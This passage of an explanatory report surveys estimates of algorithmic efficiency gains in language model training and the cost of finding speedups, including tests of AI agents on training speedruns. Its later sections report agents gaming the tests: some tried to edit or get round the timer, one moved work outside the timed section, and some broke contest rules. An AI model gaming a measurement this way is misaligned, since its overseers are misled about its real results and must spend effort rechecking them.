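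The figure of 22,000 is much less certain than the halving time it comes from. Halving every 8.4 months for nine years gives a gain of only about 7,400-fold. A 22,000-fold gain requires halving every 7.5 months, which is close to the 7.8 months that Ho and colleagues got by pooling their ten best versions. Across the interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, the gain ranges from 190-fold to 17 million-fold.

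Ho and colleagues note that their data contain no gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, and that some methods may help only large models. They also credit most of the improvement to compute, which grew about a million-fold over the same years. Using the Shapley rule, they attribute 60 to 95% of the gains between pairs of well-known models to larger models and more data, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. Algorithms account for about 7% of the gain between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3.

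### Budgets that depend on methods

The formula wrongly assumes that everyone who publishes a model on the same date has equally good methods. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, which used roughly a tenth as much compute as two families of models from 2023 to reach the same HellaSwag scores.

Such differences would only add noise if they were unrelated to the size of the training run. But Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias can also run the other way, because a company whose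 methods are already ahead may see no need to collect as much data as its rivals. The regression then underestimates the effect of data and attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

Whitfill suspects the second error because Ho and colleagues' regression gives an exponent β of about 0.04, while experiments that held the method fixed and varied only the size of the model and dataset gave about 0.37. The yearly growth in data efficiency is b/β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 cuts the estimated growth to about a ninth.

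If this correction applied to the whole rate of progress, the gain over nine years would fall from 22,000-fold to about threefold. Whitfill calls it a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that Ho and colleagues left out E, which makes the fitted exponents smaller. Because this shrinks b as well as β, correcting only β overstates the problem.

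Whitfill's formulas also imply that selection could push β from 0.37 down to 0.04 only if models with ten times as much text as others of the same year used it about eight times less efficiently. This may be partly true, because many older models learned from the small training sets that come with WikiText and the Penn Treebank, and a token of matching text improves results on those tests more than a token from the general web. But selection seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

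Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression's estimate was 16.5% a year when the correlation between the quality of the methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% a year when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much methods vary within a year, which Whitfill had to assume.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The essay also uses updated data to give a wider interval for the original estimate, with a gain of 3-fold a year and a range from 1.5 to 64. To address the problem, Whitfill suggests running experiments, in which researchers choose the method and the compute themselves.

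### Rebuilding the inventions one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text, using 20 tokens per parameter, so one run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. They then replaced one modern feature at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

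| Newer feature | Older feature | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer | Rescaling them afterward | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding (RoPE) | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of rescaling | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule for the step size | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

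An activation is a function that a network applies to values between layers. GeLU is a smooth variant of ReLU, and SwiGLU adds a second set of values that controls how much of each signal passes through.

Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others. Their AdamW result shows how much such tests depend on tuning. Plain gradient descent did very badly with batches of more than 128, and came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW only after the team adopted small batches and high momentum, which other researchers had recommended in 2025.

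The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with older versions of the activation, position encoding, normalization and schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Multiplying the gains from Jordan's CIFAR-10 features gave the same kind of error. The size of the Transformer error is uncertain, because 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

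The comparison with an LSTM covers a longer period. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer compares the tokens with one another directly. At a loss of 5.3, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

For inventions that are hard to test in such small models, the team relied on other papers. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, save about a factor of 2. Better datasets save about 3 and better tokenizers about 1.6. Together with the experiments, this gives

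7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 = 76,

which is about 290 times short of 22,000.

### The same change at two sizes

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute. With an irreducible loss of 1.9, the curves are

modern Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^−0.093

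LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^−0.067,

where C is training compute in FLOPs. The difference between the exponents looks small. But each time compute rises tenfold, the Transformer's reducible loss (the part above 1.9) falls by 19% and the LSTM's by only 14%. The LSTM therefore needs more and more extra compute to keep up. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives the following, though the last rows are rough because the published exponents have only two significant digits.

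| Transformer's compute | Loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.20 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁵ | 5.37 | 6.2 × 10¹⁵ | 6.2 |
| 10¹⁶ | 4.70 | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.73 | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ | 91 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.09 | 5.4 × 10²² | 540 |
| 10²² | 2.68 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |

The gain grows as C^0.39 (0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39), so the same design change yields a factor of 6 in a run that takes minutes and a factor of thousands in a large one. Extrapolated to less compute, the curves cross near 10¹³ FLOPs, below which the LSTM would be the better choice.

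Most other inventions did not change the slope this way. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093, and switching the optimizer from AdamW to plain gradient descent also barely changed the slope. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gains from these inventions as the same at every scale.

These results also suggest how the earlier regression accounted for the missing factor. Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's contribution separately and found a gain of 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOPs and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. The gain hardly grows with compute because, in their formula, a Transformer can lower the loss only by a fixed percentage. If the true advantage kept growing as models got larger, the formula could fit that growth only as improvement over time, which Ho and colleagues' method treats as a steady stream of new inventions.

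### More parameters or more text

The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. Under their rule, ten times as much compute means 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as many tokens. DeepMind's 2022 study, which introduced the Chinchilla model, found that the two should grow at similar rates. Its fitted formula gives 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as many tokens for the same increase in compute.

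The two rules diverge as compute budgets grow. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while Chinchilla's gives 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the resulting savings from the two formulas, without training any models. The newer rule gives a gain of about 2.6-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOPs but saves only about 7% at 10¹⁸, where the two rules happen to give similar models. The gain is 3.4-fold at 10²² and 7-fold at 10²³. A researcher who started at 10¹⁶ and tested both rules on steadily larger models would at first have seen the advantage nearly disappear.

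### Extrapolating across five orders of magnitude

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, which follows the long-run trend for notable models and is far below the largest runs of that year. Their total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360.

The factor of 352 comes from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, and the factor of 3.7 comes from switching to Chinchilla's rule. The factor of 2.6 covers all the gains that don't depend on scale. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

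The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times that figure. Better data, tokenizers and many small inventions could explain the difference, but so could a small error in the exponents. If the gap between the Transformer's exponent and the LSTM's were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOPs unchanged, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives 6,930, twice the figure in the latest revision, and both are well inside that range.

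The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the estimate for 2023 extends their curve by about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, who otherwise finds the argument persuasive, considers this extrapolation its main weakness. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper, just as they improved the results of plain gradient descent. A second LSTM layer didn't help, at least at the sizes the team tried.

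The yearly rate also depends on the dates chosen. Gundlach and colleagues spread their total over the eleven years from 2012 and get 2.1-fold a year, while Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold total covers the nine years from 2014. All of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues count came after 2014, so spreading their total over the same nine years gives 2.5-fold a year, close to Ho and colleagues' 3-fold.

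A more basic problem is that the rate depends on the old method used as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the fitted exponents imply that the model's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

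### Gains that a small contest misses

A speedrun uses little compute, so it can measure an invention's benefit only at that scale. Training runs in the NanoGPT contest used 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs at the start and about 5 × 10¹⁷ by late 2025. If a similar contest at 10¹⁸ FLOPs had started with an LSTM, switching to a Transformer would have produced a 91-fold gain, about 1/35 of the gain at 10²² FLOPs. Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's would have produced a modest 7% gain.

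*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this with a simple formula. Economists usually assume that

capability = A × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only while A is below T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 100 does nothing. A contest with fixed compute would then show no progress at all, even if its participants had found methods that would transform a larger model. The appendix in which this formula appears treats Gundlach and colleagues' results as conclusive evidence against the usual assumption. That goes too far for an extrapolation of five orders of magnitude, but the slopes do differ clearly over the range that the team measured.

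Small contests can also exaggerate. Muon's advantage over a well-tuned AdamW shrank as models grew, and some speedrun methods failed in nanochat.

For models that stay small, the two kinds of evidence roughly agree. From earlier fits, Gundlach calculated a gain of 155-fold between 2012 and 2023 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, which is

155^(1/11) = 1.58 times a year.

The speedrun improved by 1.61 times a year from 2019 to 2026, which Gundlach calls suspiciously close to the rate from the experiments in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. The agreement is partly luck, because much of the experiments' 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer, which predates the speedrun's period. From 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the predicted gain is 2.85-fold based on the experiments and 6.77-fold at the speedrun's rate. Gundlach suggests that contestants may have fitted their programs to the benchmark,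 and that the experiments probably missed some inventions.

At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the algorithmic gain over a decade may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give. Most of the benefit of the period's inventions therefore went to developers who could afford very large runs. For the same reason, a researcher with little compute could test the next important method and see little improvement.

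### Byrnes's doubts about the exponential

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. Suppose the Transformer was N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers had only built larger Transformers between those years, a comparison with the LSTM would show a further tenfold gain, or nearly 40% a year, even though the algorithms had not changed.

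One commenter doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would make this mistake, because their data include many models from after 2018 with different compute budgets. If later models were no better for the same compute, the regression should show no progress. This argument would hold if the data were plentiful and the formula had a separate slope for Transformers. But the preferred version uses the same exponents for every kind of model, and compute and time rise together so closely in the data that their effects are hard to separate.

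Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts models, under 1.5 for the features that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2 for everything they left out. Together these come to about 30% a year, which halves the compute needed every 2.6 years. He stresses that he is not an expert and wrote the essay quickly.

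His first version estimated these improvements at only 3 to 5 times. He raised the figure after a commenter listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that the experiments hadn't covered, including new ways of balancing the work among experts and of predicting several tokens at once. The commenter estimated that Muon alone gave a factor of 2, well above the 1.1 to 1.4 that Wen and colleagues measured. Gundlach's team replied that they knew of these methods but had set out to explain the period up to early 2023, and most of the methods came later.

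The same commenter challenged Byrnes's estimate that engineering had made training up to 20 times as efficient. Published utilisation figures for large runs have hardly moved:

| Training run | Year | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, one chip | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

Byrnes accepted the point and rewrote that part. He still thinks engineering can save a factor of 20 over a careless first program, but utilisation can't pass 100%, so such work can't keep producing exponential gains. He suspects it explains a 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that the yearly gain was perhaps 4-fold. If a company buys more chips, sees utilisation drop from 60% to 40% and then restores it, its engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold improvement. Anyone who also counts the new chips at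 60% utilisation has counted that improvement twice.

Another reply concerned post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason through problems. Byrnes had set this aside as hard to express as efficiency. The commenter objected that a small model with good post-training can match a much larger one without it, which is an efficiency gain by the ordinary definition. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning training improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, though the resulting models use more computation for every answer. Both sides have a point, because the size of the gain depends on the measure. Reasoning training does little to reduce the loss on Wikipedia text, so Ho and colleagues' figures would not reflect it, but it greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming.

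### Estimates from benchmark scores

For recent years, test scores are therefore a better measure than loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. It then assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared Llama models of different sizes from the same generation, whose developers had used the same recipe throughout. This deals with part of Whitfill's objection, since the quality of the methods is the same within each family. They estimated k at 0.168 on average and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

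e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 a year.

The researchers could estimate k for only three model families, which is the main weakness of the result. The first two generations of Llama give yearly gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers have no good explanation for Llama 3.1's much higher figure. The central estimate rises to 9-fold a year if they follow the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones.

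The formula also assumes that k is constant, so that a gain is the same at every scale. If a method steepened the curve, as the Transformer did, b would rise when developers built larger models, and the rise would look like new progress.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher figure for 2023 to 2025, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute to date. The figure therefore includes gains from post-training and from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Estimates of training compute usually count only the small model's run. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier, larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold leaves out the compute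 used to train the larger model.

Anson Ho's best guess is now that efficiency across all of training improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He is uneasy about this rate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are not very different. He suspects that better data explain much of the gap and scale-dependent changes some of the rest, but he isn't sure that together they account for all of it.

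## What it costs to find a speedup

Estimates of yearly progress in language models, whether 3-fold or 10-fold, come from comparing finished training runs. They leave out the compute used to search for improvements, so if developers run more and larger experiments every year, part of the gain credited to algorithms may come from extra compute. Speedruns are a good place to measure this search compute, because the runs are cheap and several groups have recorded what people and AI agents spent on finding improvements.

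### Confirming a small improvement

Most improvements to a well-tuned program are small, and results vary by chance, so a developer needs many runs to tell a real improvement from a lucky one. Jordan's figure of 133 runs to confirm a gain of 0.02 points in CIFAR-10 accuracy assumes that single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, and it matches the formula

(1.645 × 0.14 ÷ 0.02)² = 133,

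where 1.645 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. With a standard ResNet-18, which takes five minutes to train, 133 runs take 11.1 hours on one chip. With the 94% program they take 7.3 minutes.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula treats the old program's average as already known and a real improvement of 0.02 points would pass the test only half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 300 runs. The number of runs grows with the square of the precision needed, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many. Testing therefore requires more runs as the large improvements run out.

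The 133 runs use 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, about five times the estimated training compute of the 2011 program that Jordan's program beat. One such test therefore uses more compute than the newer program saves in one training run.

Jordan's experiments on alternating flip, the feature that shortened training from 10.8 epochs to 9.9, were much larger. They covered three versions of the training program at four training lengths. Each combination had 400 runs with alternating flips and 400 with random flips. That makes 9,600 runs in total, if Jordan used the same trained networks to test predictions with and without averaging over several views. These runs would have needed about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly 80,000 times the compute of one record run, but at the speed of these programs they would have taken less than three days on one A100. Someone who only wanted the record could have skipped most of them,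 because they were meant to show that the feature works in general.

### What people spend on one percent

In July 2026, METR estimated how long it takes people to speed up NanoGPT training. Two of the contest's most prolific contributors recalled spending a total of 142 hours on six of their records, for a combined improvement of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed. One contributor spent about three days over Christmas trying some 30 ideas to get the largest of the six improvements, 3.1%.

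METR also had an AI model estimate the hours of work spent on each record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. This gave a total of about 1,650 hours for the whole contest up to April 2026, or about $250,000 at $150 an hour.

Roughly the first $50,000 paid for the 15-fold speedup up to January 2025, and the other $200,000 cut the remaining time by 57%. It takes about 270 successive cuts of 1% to make a program 15 times as fast, and 84 to shorten its time by 57%, so the average costs are

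$50,000 ÷ 270 ≈ $185 and $200,000 ÷ 84 ≈ $2,400.

METR rounds these to $200 and $2,500 for each 1%. The early improvements were cheap because contestants mostly imported techniques that other researchers had already discovered. METR's figures leave out that earlier work, as well as the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas. Uncertainty in the correction factor alone means that each 1% could have taken anywhere from about 11 to 26 hours of work.

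Computing was a small part of the cost of finding a speedup. Each of the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, or around $280 a record, compared with about $3,600 a record for labour. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of them told METR. But at $3 an hour for an H100, each contributor's computing budget would pay for 5,000 to 7,000 runs of the March 2026 record program. The search therefore used thousands of times as much compute as one record run, but was still cheap because the runs are so short.

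METR compares these costs with a formula that economists use for research:

growth rate of A = R × A^(−β),

where A is efficiency and R is research effort. If β were 1, doubling the efficiency would double the effort needed for the next 1%. Between records of 3 minutes and 1.5 minutes, efficiency doubled while the cost of each 1% hardly changed, so β was close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Brunborg's lookup table, a few months later, didn't fit the pattern at all. At 16 hours for each 1%, cutting the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds would have taken about 2,800 hours, more than METR's estimate for the entire contest up to April.

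### Six agents with $10,000 each

AI agents had already contributed to the contest by then. METR counted four official records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an agent alongside a person. Teams had built all four agents specially for this kind of research, and METR judged their contributions relatively shallow. One contribution, for example, improved how the program reads memory.

To compare agents with people on cost, METR gave six AI models the program that set the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model. The agents could time their programs any number of times. METR kept the timer and the loss calculation in files the agents couldn't edit, because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the test.

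METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people would achieve the same improvement as the agent. An agent is the better buy only for budgets below its horizon. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%. People should have managed about 4% for $10,000.

The agents' own timings had shown larger gains. When METR timed the programs again, more than 40 times each, the gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the fastest will select lucky timings along with good ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. Among 650 variants with no real speedup, each timed once, the fastest would typically look about three standard deviations faster than the original.

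The contest's maintainer reviewed what was left and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, which the model found by studying how long each step took. Most of the other accepted changes adjusted settings, which the maintainer thought less useful for other models. The rejected changes fitted the program too closely to the exact target, for example by freezing part of the network once the loss was almost low enough.

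The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of each 1% | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedups don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence than the horizons. METR also thinks its setup was wasteful. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs, so one agent could spend more on chips in five days than both interviewed contributors had spent on all their records. The test covered only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone.

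### Ten thousand runs and a ready supply of ideas

A larger search took place on the contest's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two coding agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Their best program needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best one written by a human.

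Dividing 14,000 hours by that 2% margin gives 7,000 chip-hours for each 1%. This is too harsh on the agents, because their first goal was only to beat 3,500 steps. Measured from 3,500 steps, the figure is about 800 chip-hours for each 1%, but this credits the agents with ideas they copied. They could read other contestants' submissions throughout, and the final Claude program relied heavily on Contra-Muon, a human contestant's method. Claude found it only because Prime Intellect's staff had restarted the agent, which then looked up the latest submissions. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

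Staff stepped in about 100 times over the two weeks, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules or got stuck. The agents were good at combining and tuning methods but much worse at removing components. One thorough round of removing components from the final Claude program and retuning the rest saved about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

Prime Intellect ran a bigger test that August, described in its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It covered 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200s and no internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best result claimed by humans was 2,600. The table shows some results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

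| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5's run used about 1,670 chip-hours, or 90 for each 1% improvement, far fewer than the agents used in May. These figures exclude other runs of the same model that Prime Intellect stopped after a day because they looked less promising. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 in the remaining 7.7 days, so the chip-hours needed per step saved rose almost eightfold.

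GPT-5.5 took part in both tests. In May, when it could read the human submissions and the other agent's notes, it eventually reached about 2,950 steps. In August it had access to neither and stopped at 3,234. It also had much less time in August, so borrowed ideas don't explain the whole difference. But in May it had reached only 3,296 before it first saw the other agent's work.

None of the August runs produced a fundamentally new method either. Almost all the models found similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own mistakes. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed.

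Some also found a way to handle noise that takes fewer training runs. Most of the noise comes from the random seed, a number that determines a training run's random choices, so comparing two programs on the same seed removes much of it. Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned that some noise remains even when the seed is the same. This was discovered in 42 runs, which made it possible to work out how small a difference could be trusted. By the formula for Jordan's example, halving the noise cuts the number of training runs needed to a quarter.

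The test is also noisy. Two runs by the same model with the same software typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours, so the 10-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little. Fable's 194-step lead is probably real.

*Prime Agent* (2026) reports that the software through which a model runs its experiments made little difference to the final records compared with this noise. But with Prime Agent, which keeps a programming session open throughout, models more often tried ideas in small simulations before starting a training run.

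Such simulations can't replace training. Muon's polynomial is supposed to bring every stretch in a matrix close to 1, and after six applications the standard version leaves them between about 0.68 and 1.13. Kimi K3 found coefficients that brought them all to within 0.001 of 1 when computed precisely enough. In training, the loss was 3.2890 with the new coefficients and 3.2868 with the old ones. A difference that small could be chance, but the new coefficients clearly didn't produce a large gain.

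### Other searches by agents

Karpathy tried a similar search in early 2026. According to Fortune (2026), an agent ran 700 experiments in two days on a small language model and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, the changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The test on a second model makes the result better evidence than a gain measured only on the program the agent was tuning. However, contestants had not spent two years removing the easy improvements from Karpathy's program, so the agent's work was not necessarily worth 11 times $2,500.

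The main speedrun is a harder test. In June, Wang (2026) noted that an automated system from the company Recursive had cut the record by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. METR estimates that people would have needed about 48 hours of work to do the same.

Intology, the company behind one of the four earlier agent-assisted records, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a test called NanoGPT-Bench. According to Prime Intellect, each agent had eight H100s for about 2.7 days and no internet access, and the agents recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

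That comparison is between one agent's 65 hours and months of work by many contestants. By METR's estimates, people put about 1,330 hours into the contest in the 15 months after January 2025, or 440 in a typical five months. An agent that recovered 10% would have done about 44 hours' worth of human work in 65 hours. The headline figure doesn't distinguish a score just under 10%, which would be respectable, from a score of 1%, which would not. The time limit also matters, since Fable made half its progress in Prime Intellect's test after the first day.

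Memorization can push scores the other way, because a model that remembers an improvement needs almost no search compute to find it. When METR started agents from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled later improvements from its training data and wrote that it would apply them. METR threw those results out. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this kind of recall.

### Claude Fable 5 on CIFAR-10

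In a July 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts to speed up Hiverge's record 1.98-second program for the CIFAR-10 race. Each model could read and write up to 100 million tokens per attempt and had no internet access. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the record. The evaluators then gave those two models Jordan's 2.59-second program with a slightly lengthened training schedule, and most of their gains came from shortening the schedule again.

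Fable reduced the time to about 1.83 seconds, a valid gain of 7.6%. It did this mainly by training first on images shrunk to 24 by 24 pixels, then on 28 by 28, and finally on the full 32 by 32. The smallest images have 56% as many pixels as the full ones, so early steps take much less compute. The network then needs slightly longer training, but the change still saves time overall. Four of Fable's five attempts included some form of this technique. It was already common in ImageNet races, including fast.ai's DAWNBench entries, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 programs, so it would be an import under METR's classification.

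During the test, Fable's programs appeared to gain 22%. Part of the difference was chance, since each program had only 4 to 16 timed runs. Much of the rest came from Fable breaking the spirit of the rules by moving work out of the timed part of the program and looking for conditions in which the same training would run faster. The other two models also tried to change what the timer measured, but less persistently. The evaluators had to take Fable's best program apart and run it 200 times to find the valid gain. This checking is part of the work of getting a speedup from an agent, but counts of tokens or chip-hours don't include it.

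### Whether the progress needed the compute

Critics object that comparing old and new methods doesn't explain what causes progress. Rerunning a 2012 network and a 2019 network shows how much less compute the newer one needs, but not whether anyone would have found it if researchers had been short of chips in the years between. They argue that better algorithms come largely from running many experiments, and that an idea may sit unused for decades until somebody has enough compute to show that it works. On this view, algorithmic progress would soon slow down if computing power stopped growing.

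Rerunning the old and new programs can't show how much of the efficiency gain depended on growth in search compute. Suppose efficiency rises 3-fold a year while search compute rises 2.5-fold. The growth in search compute might cause all the progress, so that efficiency would stay still without it. Or researchers might have had the same ideas anyway, and efficiency would have risen 3-fold a year with no growth in search compute. The reruns would give the same results in either case.

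These growth rates are close to the real ones. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute used in experiments behind 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

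| Innovation | Compute in the original experiments (FLOPs) |
|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens (2016) | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| AdamW (2018) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm (2019) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips (2020) | negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |

Those who think compute matters less reply that researchers mostly test ideas in many small runs, and use a big run only once they can largely predict the result. Barnett's figures partly support this. About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than the training of GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 used negligible compute, often because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and so can be tested without a full training run. They may still need a lot of hardware.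 Researchers tested ZeRO, for example, on chips with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP per second, equal to about 50 H100s.

The speedruns support the reply too. NanoGPT contestants kept finding improvements with a few thousand dollars' worth of chips, and the cost of each 1% gain stayed about the same for over a year. But many of their ideas came from papers, and the contest's accounts don't include the cost of producing those papers.

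Barnett's figures have the same gap. They cover only published experiments and miss failed attempts, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most of the later tests on larger models, so actual search compute was higher. Researchers could still have needed less compute than they used, because people with fewer chips would plan more carefully and stop bad runs sooner. Barnett also counts every innovation equally. If the half that a limit would have ruled out included the most valuable ones, progress would have slowed by much more than half.

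"Small" is also relative to the largest training runs of the day. Barnett calculates that, if the trend continued, a typical compute-using innovation in 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOPs of experiments. That would be 1% to 10% of the training compute of a leading 2025 model, but about a thousand times that of the largest GPT-2. Small runs can also understate the benefit of a method whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did.

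## How forecasters use these estimates

Many forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability depend on a yearly efficiency gain. The forecaster combines it with the growth of training compute:

effective compute after t years = today's training compute × gᵗ × aᵗ,

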